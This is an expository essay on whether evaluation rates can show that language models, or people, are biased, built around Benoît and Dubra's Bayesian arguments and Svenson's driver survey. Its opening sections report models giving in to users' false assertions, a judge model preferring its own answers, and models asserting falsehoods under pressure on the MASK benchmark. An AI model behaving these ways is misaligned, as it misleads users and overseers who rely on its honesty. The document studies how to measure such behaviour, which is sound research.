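# When population-level evaluation statistics cannot establish that a model is biased

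## What an evaluation statistic reports and what a charge of bias claims

Developers and outside researchers evaluate language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving them large sets of questions or tasks and tallying the results. The result of an evaluation is usually a rate or an average over hundreds or thousands of answers. Many evaluations test for bias, meaning a systematic departure from what the evidence supports. Four common charges are that a model is overconfident, that it is sycophantic (it moves toward a user's view more than the user's statement warrants as evidence), that it favors its own output when it acts as a judge, and that it deceives.

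Psychologists described people as overconfident long before anyone said the same of models, and some economists replied that the usual data could not support the claim. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argued that most people in a group could rank themselves above average at a simple task without anyone reasoning badly. Whether a similar reply applies to language models depends on what each statistic measures.

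### Four findings about models

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models six sets of questions, from true-or-false trivia to logic puzzles, and had the models state how sure they were. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Confidence does not always exceed accuracy, however. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave newer models a chart-reading quiz. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 97.8% confidence and 84.3% accuracy, while Fable 5, an Anthropic model, averaged 89.3% confidence and 97.1% accuracy.

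Models also change their answers when a user objects. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), they did so in 4 to 11% of cases after a bare "Are you sure?" and in 15 to 34% after the user asserted something false.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of the head-to-head comparisons.

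The standard test for false statements is MASK, which uses prompts that give a model some reason to assert a falsehood. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared what models asserted under that pressure with their answers to neutral questions on the same points. Across ten models, the share of contradictions ranged from 26.6% to 63%. Later MASK results vary just as widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists several models near 45% honest and one, gpt-oss-120b, at 88.3%.

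Each of these numbers describes many answers. A charge of bias is a claim about particular beliefs or statements, for example that the model was surer than its evidence allowed on one question, or that it gave in without good reason in one conversation. Inferring the charge from the number takes an argument, and the number often fits more than one explanation. Claude Opus 5 would win nearly all the comparisons it judges if it favored its own prose, but also if it had written the best answers, and the other judges did rank it first. Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that a single rate of changed answers combines corrected mistakes with abandoned correct answers.

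### Credence, evidence and Bayes' rule

A credence is the probability that an agent gives to a claim. A prior is the set of credences the agent holds before seeing a given piece of evidence. A signal is a piece of evidence that bears on a question without settling it, such as testimony from a usually reliable witness. The base rate is the share of all cases in which something is true.

Bayes' rule tells an agent how far a signal should move its credence. For a claim H and a signal s:

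P(H given s) = P(H) × P(s given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(s given H) + P(not H) × P(s given not H)]

For example, suppose a program answers 1,000 quiz questions and gets 700 right, a base rate of 70%. A second program checks the answers and passes 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so 630 right answers and 90 wrong ones pass, 720 in all. Somebody who knows these rates and sees that a particular answer passed should raise their credence that it is right from 0.70 to 630/720, or 0.875. If the answer failed, they should lower their credence to 70/280, or 0.25.

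The credences in this example average out to the base rate (720 at 0.875 and 280 at 0.25 give an average of 0.70), so the signals have spread people's opinions out without shifting their average. In 90 of the 720 cases at 0.875, this careful reasoner will be 87.5% sure of a wrong answer.

The reasoner is also calibrated, meaning that claims held at a given confidence prove true at that rate, so claims held at 80% are true 80% of the time. This calibration depends on the prior matching the base rate as well as on good reasoning. Suppose the next batch of questions is harder and only half the answers are right, but the reasoner can't know this. Now 450 right answers and 150 wrong ones pass. The reasoner still gives each of them 0.875, but only 75% are right. An evaluator who compared confidence with accuracy on the passed answers would report a gap of 12.5 points, even though the arithmetic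 was as careful as before.

### Wrong beliefs and unwarranted ones

A fair bet that loses illustrates the distinction. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, and everyone betting on it knows this, so a ticket that pays $10 on heads is worth $6. One player buys a ticket for $6 and loses when the coin lands tails, but there was nothing wrong with a credence of 0.6. Another player feels 95% sure of heads, pays $9 for the same kind of ticket, and wins. That player had no grounds for being 95% sure, even though the bet won.

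One toss is a small sample, and over many tosses luck often evens out. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst 2023), a philosopher's examination of calibration studies, gives two cases where it doesn't. In one, the 60% coin lands heads only 30 times in 100, and the person who expected 60 was just "unlucky". This matters little in practice, since such a coin does that about once in a billion runs, and anyone who saw it happen would have reason to doubt the 60%. The other case doesn't depend on luck. An urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. The right credence in heads is 0.6 for every toss, but either all ten tosses will land heads or none will, so a bettor with that credence is certain to be badly calibrated despite having made no mistake.

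The problem in the urn case is that all ten outcomes depend on a single fact. Having many answers protects an evaluator against luck only to the extent that the answers are independent evidence, and a model whose training data included one bad source may give a hundred wrong answers for that one reason. (The application to training data is an inference from the urn case, not Dorst's own.) Dorst gives a human example, Georgie, whose geography teacher handed out an outdated textbook. Georgie is misinformed about many places but need not have reasoned badly about any of them.

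*Overconfidence?* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) introduced the terms "apparent overconfidence" and "true overconfidence". Apparent overconfidence is a pattern across a population that looks like overconfidence, whether or not anyone has made an error. True overconfidence is confidence higher than the holder's evidence warrants. Evaluators can observe apparent overconfidence directly, but to establish true overconfidence they need to know, or be able to bound, how much confidence the evidence warranted.

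### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy reviewed the psychological literature, found that researchers used the word "overconfidence" in three senses, and illustrated them with a ten-question quiz.

- Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did. A student believes he got five questions right and got three.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself higher among others than one's evidence warrants. A student guesses that hers was the best score in the class when half the class beat her.
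- Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking for a range that has a 90% chance of containing some number, such as the length of the Nile. People's ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

The quiz examples for overestimation and overplacement describe errors as an outsider with the answer key would score them. They don't show whether the student had good reason for the guess, which is why the definition of overplacement above refers to evidence.

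People can be overconfident about their scores without being overconfident about their rank. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants eighteen quizzes of varying difficulty. On the hard quizzes, participants scored 0.71 out of 10 on average but thought they had scored 1.50. On those same quizzes, they also tended to believe, mistakenly, that they had done worse than other people.

Evaluations of models mostly measure confidence one answer at a time, as Michael and colleagues did. Moore and Healy warn that this format confounds overestimation with overprecision. Someone who is too sure that an answer is right both overestimates their performance on that question and is too certain about the fact. Measuring the two separately requires a different design, such as asking the respondent to predict a total score and assign a probability to every possible total.

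If most people think they are better than average, that suggests overplacement only if "average" means the median. The median is the middle value when everyone is lined up in order, so at most half of a group can be above it. More than half can be above the mean. If nine people score 50 on a test and one scores 0, the mean is 45 and nine out of ten beat it. The best-known data on overplacement come from Ola Svenson's 1981 survey, in which most drivers placed themselves in the safer half.

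### The inference in dispute

The step from statistic to charge is seldom written out. When it is, it looks like this:

1. If every belief in the population were rational, the pattern could not arise.
2. The pattern has arisen.
3. So some of the beliefs are irrational.

The argument is valid, and evaluators usually count well enough to establish premise 2. The dispute is over premise 1. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, call the usual reasoning about rankings flawed. On that reasoning, only half of people can be in the top half, so if more than half claim to be there, somebody "must" be in error. Dorst makes a parallel complaint about calibration studies, which infer that people are irrational because they are wrong about how often they are right. Dorst could find no study that stated the assumptions needed to justify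 this inference.

For the findings about models, premise 1 would have to be roughly as follows. The wording is a reconstruction, and it extends the economists' argument to sycophancy, self-preference and deception, which they did not discuss.

- A model whose credences all fitted its evidence would be right as often as it was confident.
- A model that gave users' objections their proper weight would not change its answers this often.
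- A judge that went by quality alone would not choose its own output this often.
- A model that asserted only what it believed would not make this many false statements.

They are not equally weak. The one about judges fails for any judge that writes the best answers. The one about false statements fails for a model that is sincerely mistaken, but Ren and colleagues anticipated this. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief and is meant to persuade, and they elicit the belief separately. Their rate therefore depends much less on how often the model is wrong, but it does depend on whether the neutral answers reveal what the model believes.

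One could also weaken premise 1 to say only that the pattern would be *less likely* if every belief were rational. The pattern would then be some evidence of irrationality, but we would still have to work out how much. Rejecting the premise altogether doesn't show that people are rational either. Benoît and Dubra explicitly say they are not claiming that people are free of overconfidence, only that better-than-average data can't settle the question.

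They argue against the version of premise 1 that seems hardest to deny. They quote the psychologists Taylor and Brown as saying that it is "logically impossible for most people to be better than average". That is true if the average is the median, but it doesn't rule out most people having good reason to think they are *probably* better than average.

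## How most of a rational population can rate itself above the median

Benoît and Dubra make their case with the example of a large population that has equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-skilled drivers. Over a given period, a low-skilled driver has a 4/5 chance of causing an accident, a medium-skilled driver has a 2/5 chance, and a high-skilled driver has no chance. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows their own type. Each driver therefore starts with a credence of 1/3 in each type and has no reason to claim to be better or worse than average. They all drive for one period, and then someone asks them how they compare with other drivers.

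With 1,500 drivers, 500 of each type, the period would on average go like this:

| | High-skilled | Medium-skilled | Low-skilled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 500 | 300 | 100 | 900 |
| Accident | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 |

A driver without an accident is one of 900, and 500 of those 900 are high-skilled. That driver's credences should be 5/9 for high, 1/3 for medium and 1/9 for low. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

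P(high given no accident) = (1/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/5) = 5/9

The median driver in this population is medium-skilled, so a driver with a clean record has a better than even chance of being above the median. The driver's expected chance of causing an accident is now 2/9 (5/9 × 0 + 1/3 × 2/5 + 1/9 × 4/5), against 2/5 for the population. A driver with a clean record is also more likely than a random driver to meet any skill threshold above the lowest, with probabilities of 8/9 against 2/3 for being at least medium-skilled and 5/9 against 1/3 for being high-skilled. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

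So 60% of the drivers should rate themselves above the median. Only 500 of those 900 are above it. The other 400 are wrong, but they made the best use of the only evidence they had.

The 600 drivers who caused an accident know that they aren't high-skilled. Their credences should be 1/3 for medium and 2/3 for low, which makes their expected chance of an accident 2/3. The average credence in being high-skilled across all drivers is 3/5 × 5/9 + 2/5 × 0 = 1/3, which equals the actual share of high-skilled drivers. The average credences for medium and low are also 1/3 and also match the actual shares.

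The 60% figure looks suspicious because it shows how many drivers rate themselves as better or worse, but not by how much. A clean record lowers a driver's expected chance of an accident by about 18 percentage points, while an accident raises it by about 27. Because 60% of drivers have a clean record and 40% have had an accident, these changes cancel out across the population.

Most people in a group can rationally favor their own chances without any special information about themselves. The economists Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini had people vote between two ways of awarding a bonus, a die roll with a 50% chance of winning or a vocabulary test in which the top half of the group would win. They treated a majority vote for the test as a sign of overconfidence. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, reran the experiment online, and nearly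 three-quarters of participants preferred the test. But a group of ten might include nine native English speakers with ordinary vocabularies and one Haitian who learned English recently. Five of the ten will win on the test, so each of the nine can reasonably put their chance at 5/9, and all nine should vote for it.

### The signalling model

To determine in general when data like these could come from a population that reasons well, Benoît and Dubra need to define such a population. They use a standard device from game theory, which they call a signalling model. It has four parts.

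- A set of types, where a person's type is their level of skill.
- A prior, which is the true distribution of types in the population. Everyone knows it, and before learning anything else each person treats themselves as a random draw from it.
- A set of signals. One signal can bundle together years of experience, such as a whole driving history.
- A likelihood for each signal and type, which is the chance that a person of that type receives that signal.

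Each person receives a signal and updates by Bayes' rule. In the driver example, the signals are "accident" and "no accident", and the likelihood of "no accident" is 1, 3/5 or 1/5 depending on the driver's type.

Data are rationalizable if some model of this kind could produce them. According to Protte, the 2011 article uses the term "rationalizing model". Benoît and colleagues use it for the same four ingredients in their later experiments.

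The definition is stricter than it may look. Benoît and Dubra require the observed share to equal the share expected under the model, because one could otherwise explain almost any survey result as a fluke. They also assume that people know exactly how skill is distributed. This makes puzzling data harder to explain, since nobody can rate themselves highly just because they underestimate everyone else. So it is no objection that real people don't know the distribution.

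However, rationalizability only requires that a suitable model exist. The people in the survey may have had quite different evidence from what the model assumes, and may have handled it badly. Benoît and Dubra note that even a group that looks underconfident could be overconfident, if its members' life experience warranted a lower opinion of themselves than they held.

### Any share short of everyone

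How large can the majority get? Benoît and Dubra prove that any share of a population short of 100% can rationally place itself above the median. Their proof is a recipe for building a model to fit whatever share one names, and it is easiest to follow with numbers. (The figures below come from putting 80% into the recipe.)

Suppose 1,000 people take a test. Of these, 450 are weak and have a 70% chance of passing, 100 are middling and have an 80% chance, and 450 are strong and have a 90% chance. The median person is middling. On average, 315 weak, 80 middling and 405 strong people pass, for a total of 800. Anyone who passes should have a credence of 405/800, or 50.6%, that they are strong. So 80% of the population can correctly say that they are more likely than not to be above the median.

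The 200 who fail include only 45 strong people, so each of them should be only 22.5% confident of being strong. Political parties exploit the same arithmetic when they gerrymander electoral districts. A party with 45% of the vote can win 80% of the districts if it takes 50.6% of the vote in each of those and only 22.5% in the rest. *Distributions of Posterior Quantiles via Matching* (Kolotilin and Wolitzky, 2024) treats apparent overconfidence and gerrymandering as instances of one mathematical problem.

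The larger the majority, the less sure its members can be. With a smaller middling group, the recipe could make the 80% up to about 56% sure of being above the median. For the recipe to make 99% of people rate themselves above the median, none of them can be more than about 50.25% sure. It cannot make everyone do so, because the average credence in being above the median must equal the share of people who really are above it, which is never more than half. If everyone's credence were over 50%, the average would be too. Because of this trade-off between how many people rate themselves highly and how sure they are, more detailed data can expose a population that really is overconfident.

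The ceiling applies to large populations, but in a small group everyone can rationally expect to be the best. Benoît and Dubra give a counterexample to the economist Colin Camerer's claim that two firms with a common prior cannot both think they are more likely to have the more skilled managers. In their example, one of two firms is more skilled, and each is equally likely to be that firm. Both take a test that the more skilled firm always passes and the other passes half the time, and each sees only its own result. Half the time both pass, and then each should think it has a 2/3 chance of being the more skilled firm.

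All these cases depend on people being unsure how good they are. If everyone were certain of their own type, they would all be right, because a person who updates by Bayes' rule can become certain of being a given type only through a signal that no other type ever receives. Only the people who are above the median would then place themselves there, and they make up at most half the population. If most people are nearly certain, the share who claim to be above the median will be close to the share who are.

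Benoît and Dubra predict from this that older drivers should appear overconfident less often than younger ones, because older drivers have more evidence about their driving. They add that their account fits Moore's observation that people are least prone to rate themselves above average on traits that are specific, public and easy to measure, which are presumably the traits they know most about.

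Experience may not always bring people that far. In Ján Zábojník's 2004 model, people have to give something up to learn about their own ability, and under certain assumptions they stop learning at a point where too many of them rate themselves highly. *Rationally misplaced confidence* (Lemoine 2024) shows that overconfidence and underconfidence can each persist among Bayesian learners when effort and ability are complementary, meaning that effort achieves more for able people. How strongly people respond to new information then depends on how hard they choose to try, so they unlearn the two errors at different rates.

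### One belief, several honest answers

So far "rating oneself above the median" has meant having a credence of more than 50% in being above it. A survey respondent might mean something else. Benoît and Dubra imagine a woman who has to rank her reaction time. She knows that times in the population are spread evenly from 1 second down to 0.1 seconds, in steps of a tenth, so that each step corresponds to a decile (a tenth of the population), with the fastest people in the 10th. She is unsure of her own time and has these credences:

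| Reaction time (seconds) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decile | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th |
| Her credence | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

She could reasonably put herself in the 7th decile, since the median of her beliefs is 0.4 seconds, the fastest time she is more likely than not to match or beat. The mean is 0.462 seconds, which rounds to 0.5 and puts her in the 6th decile. The mode, her single most likely time, is 0.3 seconds, which puts her in the 8th.

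The question asks her to summarize six credences in one number, so none of these answers is uniquely correct. The useful number depends on what the researcher wants to know. The median predicts whether she would take an even-money bet that she is faster than a given share of people. The mean would be a better guide if the bet paid out according to how much faster or slower she was.

Whether someone rates himself above or below average can depend on how he summarizes his beliefs. Benoît and colleagues describe a man who has never taken an IQ test. He thinks there is a 45% chance that his IQ is 80, a 45% chance that it is 110 and a 10% chance that it is 115. The population median is 100. He could honestly rate himself above the median, because he is 55% sure that he is, or below it, because his expected IQ is 97.

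If people report their means, the results become more extreme. Benoît and Dubra prove that 99% of a population can rationally believe that their mean skill exceeds the skill of 99% of the population. The differences in skill can be small, as an example based on their proof shows. Suppose 10,000 people take a test. Of these, 9,800 have a 99% chance of passing, 100 have a 98.5% chance, and 100 have a 99.5% chance. About 9,900 people pass. Passing is very slight evidence of higher skill, so someone who passes should raise their expected skill from 99% to about 99.00005%. That is higher than the actual skill of everyone except the top 100.

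But each of these 9,900 people rightly has a credence of only about 1% that they are in the top 1%. The result depends on people comparing their own expected skill with other people's actual skill, in a population where nearly everyone is tied. Still, it shows that a ranking can be almost worthless as evidence when nobody knows how the respondents arrived at it.

### Are the signals contrived?

A skeptic could accept the mathematics and still doubt that it has much to do with drivers. If the theorem allows any invented signals, it may work only with signals that nobody receives in real life.

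Some of the later mathematics might add to that suspicion, because it uses a scheme that doesn't resemble how people learn about their driving. Kolotilin and Wolitzky found that this single scheme can generate every pattern of median self-rankings that Bayesian updating allows. Each person learns that they are at one of two percentiles exactly 50 points apart, such as the 20th or the 70th, with equal chances. Any ranking between the two is then a median of that person's beliefs, so everybody could place themselves in the upper half.

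Benoît and Dubra anticipated the objection and showed that the result about the median doesn't require anything so unusual. In what they call a testing model, everyone takes a single pass-or-fail test, such as going a year without an accident, and a person's type is their chance of passing. Even when skill is distributed symmetrically around the median, such a test can lead any share of people below 100% to rate themselves above the median. The 80% example above has this form.

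In another version of the example, skill is spread evenly. A group of people are told that "g-ability", a trait they have never heard of, varies uniformly from 0 to 1 in the population. They have no idea how much of it they have. They then take an easy test, which a person with ability *t* passes with probability 0.7 + 0.2*t*. About 80% pass. Those who pass aren't surprised, but they should become slightly more confident. The median of their beliefs about their own ability rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the mean rises to 0.52. About 80% of the group therefore have reason to rate themselves above average.

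If the test is hard, so that the chance of passing is 0.1 + 0.2*t*, about 80% fail. The group's median belief falls to 0.47, so most of the group should rate themselves *below* average. The waiting-room example reverses in the same way. If the vocabulary test were in Haitian Creole, the Haitian would take one of the five winning places, and the other nine would each have a 4/9 chance of winning and should vote for the die.

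Under the general theorem, a population is no more likely to rate itself above the median than below it, so the theorem can't explain why surveys so often find people above. Benoît and Dubra admit that a consistent tendency in one direction would be a puzzle, but the direction varies. People often rate themselves below average at difficult tasks, as Moore and Healy's participants did on the hard quizzes. The testing model predicts this reversal, which partly answers the doubt. In a separate working paper, Healy and Moore had explained the same reversal by supposing that people don't know how hard their test is, and so credit some of an easy success to their own ability. In Benoît and Dubra's model, the reversal appears even when everyone knows exactly how hard the test is.

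The pass-or-fail model sorts people into only two groups, so it can explain how many rate themselves above the median but not how people spread themselves over ten deciles in a survey. Real drivers know about their near misses, eyesight and reflexes as well as their accidents, so a realistic model needs many signals. That raises the question of what a reasonable set of signals would be.

Benoît and Dubra suggest that more skilled people should tend to get better signals. This does rule some data out. Suppose 100 people sort themselves into quarters by the median of their beliefs, and that almost nobody chooses the bottom two quarters while about 50 choose the third and about 50 the top. Without the restriction on signals, a rational population could come as close as one likes to this pattern. With it, the population can't get that close, for a reason that comes down to counting:

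1. Each of the 50 in the top group needs at least an even chance of belonging in the top quarter. At least 25 of them must therefore belong there, and that is everyone in the top quarter.
2. Each of the 50 in the third group needs at least an even chance of belonging in the upper half. The top quarter is already used up, so this group must contain all 25 people from the third quarter.
3. The other 25 people in the top group must then come from the bottom half.

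People a little above the median would never get the best signal, while half of those below the median would. No sensible driving record works like that. (The counting is an informal version of the argument. Benoît and Dubra state the result for shares very close to these.)

Benoît and Dubra do construct reasonable signals for a milder pattern, in which an eighth of the population chooses each of the two lower quarters and three-eighths chooses each of the two upper ones. Three-quarters of the people then place themselves in the upper half, and better drivers still get better signals. If people report their means instead of their medians, reasonable signals can produce any pattern in which every band contains at least one person. The objection that the signals are contrived therefore fails against the claim about the median, but it has some force when a survey records finer rankings and there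 is reason to think that people answered with their medians.

One old study suggests that real drivers don't learn from accidents in the way the example supposes. In 1965 Preston and Harris interviewed drivers who had recently been in accidents. These drivers rated themselves much closer to an expert driver than to a poor one, about as close as a comparison group without accidents did. Benoît and Dubra acknowledge that this tends to go against their reasoning, but they point out that the drivers were still in the hospital and that many faced serious legal and financial trouble over the crash. Police blamed 34 of them in their reports, and only 15 admitted responsibility. People in that position have good reason not to tell an interviewer that they drive badly, even if they believe it.

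## Which data can rule out a rational population

Almost any majority of a rational population can place themselves above the median, but the members' credences must still average out to the truth, as in the driver example. Benoît and colleagues derived three tests from this constraint and ran two experiments to see whether real people would pass them.

### Three tests from one fact

Suppose 200 people out of 1,000 receive the same signal, and 120 of the 200 are in the top half. If they know how common the signal is at each level of skill, Bayes' rule gives each of them a credence of 60% that they are in the top half. Their credences add up to 120, the number of them who are actually there. The same is true for every other signal, so the credences of all 1,000 people add up to 500. Chance can make the credences and the actual counts differ noticeably in a small sample, but in a large population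 the difference is proportionally small.

The tests use four quantities. The top group makes up a share *y* of the population (0.5 for the top half). A share *x* of the population has a credence of at least *q* that they are in that group. A share *x̃* of the population has such a credence and is in the top group.

| Test | What the researcher must know | What holds in a rational population |
|---|---|---|
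| Average test | Everyone's credence | Average credence = *y* |
| Share test | How many people are at least *q* confident | *qx* ≤ *y* |
| Hit-rate test | How many people are at least *q* confident, and how many of them are in the top group | *qx* ≤ *x̃* |

(The names are only labels. Benoît and colleagues number their theorems, and they state the two inequalities for cases where *q* is larger than *y*.)

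The average test restates the fact that credences average out to the base rate. The share test follows from it, because the confident people contribute at least *qx* to the average even if everyone else's credence is zero. The average is *y*, so *qx* can't be more than *y*. *A Proper Test of Overconfidence* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2008) gives the example of ten people about to take a math test. If seven of them each think they have at least an even chance of finishing in the top three, then on average at least 3.5 of them should finish there, which is impossible because there are only three places. Six of them could rationally think so, for example if those six have advanced degrees in mathematics and the other four stopped after high school, so that the six are competing for the three places.

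The hit-rate test considers only people who have a credence of at least *q* that they are in the top group. In a rational population, their credences must add up to the number of them who are in that group. Since each credence is at least *q*, at least a share *q* of these people must be in the top group. For example, if they are all at least 80% sure, at least 80% of them should be right.

A rational population could produce any data that satisfy the relevant condition, so the same numbers cannot support a stricter test. Suppose half of 1,000 people think they have an even chance of being in the top 30%. Here *qx* is 0.25 and *y* is 0.30, so the data pass the share test. A signal that reaches 250 of the 300 people in the top group and 250 of the other 700 could produce these beliefs in a rational population. The 500 people who receive it should be 50% sure that they are in the top group,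 and the remaining 500, of whom 50 are in the top group, should be 10% sure.

The share test is the weakest of the three. Data that fail it also fail the hit-rate test, since *x̃* is never larger than *y*, and they fail the average test too. But the average test and the hit-rate test detect different mistakes. Suppose half of a population is 80% sure of being in the top half and the other half is 20% sure, but both groups are equally likely to be there. The average credence is 50%, so the data pass the average test, but they fail the hit-rate test because only half of the confident people are right. Now suppose the confident half is right 80% of the time, while everyone else is 50% sure and only 20% of them are in the top half. These data pass the hit-rate test but fail the average test, because the average credence is 65% instead of 50%.

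The share test is still useful because it works on old surveys that never recorded how people performed. It also requires only a simple choice from each person, which people may give more reliably than an exact probability.

Passing these tests doesn't show that a population is rational. In an example from Benoît and colleagues, similar to the Haitian Creole test, ten people take a Japanese vocabulary quiz and only one knows Japanese. The other nine each have a 4/9 chance of finishing in the top half, so only the Japanese speaker should prefer a bet on their own score to a coin flip. If two of the nine also bet on themselves, they are overconfident. Yet the group easily passes the share test. It also passes the hit-rate test, because the Japanese speaker's success raises the average number of bettors who finish in the top half to 1.9 out of three. Asking all ten for their credences could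 reveal the overconfidence. If the two put their chances at 60% and everyone else gave the correct probability, the average would be 53%.

### Svenson's drivers

We can apply the share test to the survey that made the better-than-average effect famous. In *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, Svenson (1981) asked people in the United States and Sweden to compare themselves with the others in the room and say which tenth of the group they belonged to. Each group had 35 to 45 people and answered about either safety or skill.

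To use the test, we have to decide what an answer meant. Suppose that people reported the median of their beliefs. Then someone who chose the ninth decile thought they had at least an even chance of being in the ninth or the tenth, so *q* is 1/2, and up to 2*y* of a rational group can place themselves in the top *y*. The table compares this limit with the survey's decile figures, which *Testing for Overconfidence Statistically* (Jin and Okui, 2018) reprints.

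| Placed themselves in the | Rational limit | US, safety | US, skill | Sweden, safety | Sweden, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 20% | 22.5% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Top 20% | 40% | 60.0% | 46.3% | 22.9% | 15.6% |
| Top 30% | 60% | 82.5% | 58.5% | 51.4% | 40.0% |
| Top 40% | 80% | 85.0% | 80.5% | 65.7% | 51.1% |

The Swedish answers pass on every row, even though 77% of the Swedes called themselves safer than the median driver. The American answers about safety fail on every row. Benoît and colleagues describe the 82.5% as a claim about skill, but it comes from the safety question. The American answers about skill exceed the limit on two rows, by 6.3 points and by half a point. The group had 41 people, so one fewer person counted in the second of these rows would have removed the half-point excess.

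Jin and Okui asked whether chance could explain the excesses in groups this small. They jointly tested the four limits in the table and the four matching limits on how many people can place themselves at the bottom. Only the American safety answers clearly violated the limits. The 46.3% was not significantly above 40%.

About 93% of the Americans who answered about skill placed themselves in the top half, compared with 88% of those who answered about safety. By this commonly reported measure, the skill group looks more biased, but a rational population can produce either percentage. The safety group's answers are the ones that suggest bias, because so many of its members placed themselves in the top three deciles.

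All of this depends on people having reported medians, which Benoît and colleagues call plausible but "by no means certain". If people reported means, Benoît and Dubra's result for means implies that a rational population could have given even the American answers. Repeating the survey can't settle which they reported. Koppel and colleagues repeated it in 2023 and got results consistent with Svenson's, which shows only that the pattern is real.

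### Betting on a quiz

Bets avoid the problem of interpreting a ranking because they don't depend on how people summarize their beliefs. If someone cares only about the money and would rather have a bet that pays $10 if they finish in the top half than a 50% chance of $10, then they think they have at least an even chance of finishing there.

Benoît and colleagues recruited people through a research center at Carnegie Mellon University and analyzed the answers of the 129 who completed every choice. They expected an easy quiz to make people look overconfident, so they used twenty simple math and logic puzzles, such as "'Meow' is to a cat as 'moo' is to what?" Participants saw sample questions and then made three choices before taking the quiz. In each choice, they could bet on their own score or draw a poker chip from a bag whose contents they knew.

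| Prize for finishing in the | Chance of winning from the bag | Share who bet on themselves | Rational limit on that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% | 74% | 100% |
| Top 30% | 50% | 51.9% | 60% |
| Top half | 60% | 64.3% | 83.3% |

The limits come from the share test. The limit for the top 30%, for example, is *y*/*q* = 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The 74% in the first row is the better-than-average effect, and it can't fail the test. The figures in the other two rows could have failed it but didn't.

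The bets also show that many participants were unsure of themselves. Of those who bet on themselves over the bag when it offered a 50% chance of winning, 22% switched to the bag when it offered 60%. Someone nearly certain of finishing in the top half wouldn't do that. So researchers can't defend the older studies by assuming that people know how good they are.

In their 2008 paper, Benoît and colleagues used only the share test and reported no evidence of overconfidence. They constructed a single rational population, with four possible signals, that would make all three bets in the observed proportions. When they later checked the bets against the participants' scores, they reached a different conclusion.

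Of the people who bet on finishing in the top 30%, at least half should have finished there, but only 32.8% did. Benoît and colleagues calculated that a sample from a rational population would do this badly less than 1% of the time. Of those who bet on themselves against the 60% bag, at least 60% should have finished in the top half, but 54.9% did. A rational population would produce a gap like that about one time in six.

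Choosing people at random would have given 30%, close to the observed 32.8%, so willingness to bet on a top score was almost useless for predicting who would get one.

Part of the reason may be that the quiz did not separate people clearly, though this is an inference from the reported scores. Of the 129 people, 21 got every question right and 33 missed only one. The top 30% had 39 places, so Benoît and colleagues had to treat the last 18 as a lottery among those 33. One mistake could move someone from a sure place to the lottery, and two meant no place. Participants who expected the quiz to separate people more clearly would have been too sure of their rank without overrating their ability. The analysis also assumes that participants and earlier test-takers performed alike, because it ranked participants against each other, while the bets were about how they compared with earlier test-takers.

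### Stating a probability

In the second experiment, seventy-four Carnegie Mellon undergraduates took a five-question practice quiz and then stated their chance of finishing in the top half on a twenty-question quiz. Having their credences directly made the average test possible.

The payment rule rewarded honest answers. After each student named a percentage, the computer drew an even number from 2 to 100. If the student's number was higher, the student won $10 if they finished in the top half. Otherwise, the student entered a lottery for $10, with the computer's number as the percentage chance of winning. Suppose someone believes their chance of finishing in the top half is 60% but says 80%. If the computer draws 70, they are left with a 60% chance of winning instead of 70%. Understating their chance can also leave them with the worse odds.

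The average answer was 67.2%. It should have been 50%, or at most about 52% given that students could only choose even numbers and did best to round up. The gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The share test again showed no failure at any level of confidence. For example, 35% of the students said they had at least an 80% chance of finishing in the top half, and up to 62% of a rational group could say so. But only 58% of these students finished in the top half, when at least 80% should have. Benoît and colleagues ran the hit-rate test at sixteen levels of confidence and found statistically significant failures at six of them. These six failures overlap, since the same students counted at several levels.

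The experiment also bears on the 1999 claim by psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning that unskilled people are unaware of their lack of skill. They based it on their report that people who performed worst on a test greatly overrated their rank, while the best performers underrated theirs.

Rational people would show a similar pattern. In the driver example, a fifth of the low-skilled drivers have clean records, and each of them has a 5/9 credence in being high-skilled. The average credence in being high-skilled is therefore 11% among low-skilled drivers and 56% among high-skilled drivers. Sorting people by their actual skill makes the low-skilled look overconfident and the high-skilled look underconfident, even though nobody has misread the evidence.

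Benoît and colleagues sorted their students by practice score instead, which was available before the students made their predictions.

| Practice score (out of 5) | Number of students | Average stated chance of the top half | Share who finished in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 55% | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 26% | 0% |
| 3 | 14 | 68% | 36% |
| 4 | 22 | 69% | 41% |
| 5 | 31 | 71% | 71% |

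The students with perfect practice scores were right on average. Those who scored 3 or 4 were almost as confident but finished in the top half only about 40% of the time. Benoît and colleagues take this as support for Kruger and Dunning's conclusion.

Nearly everyone answered as if they had a perfect practice score. Students who scored 3 may not have known which answers they had missed, and so had no reason to be less confident than those who scored 5. That could justify giving the same answer as everyone else, but the answer should then have been close to 50%.

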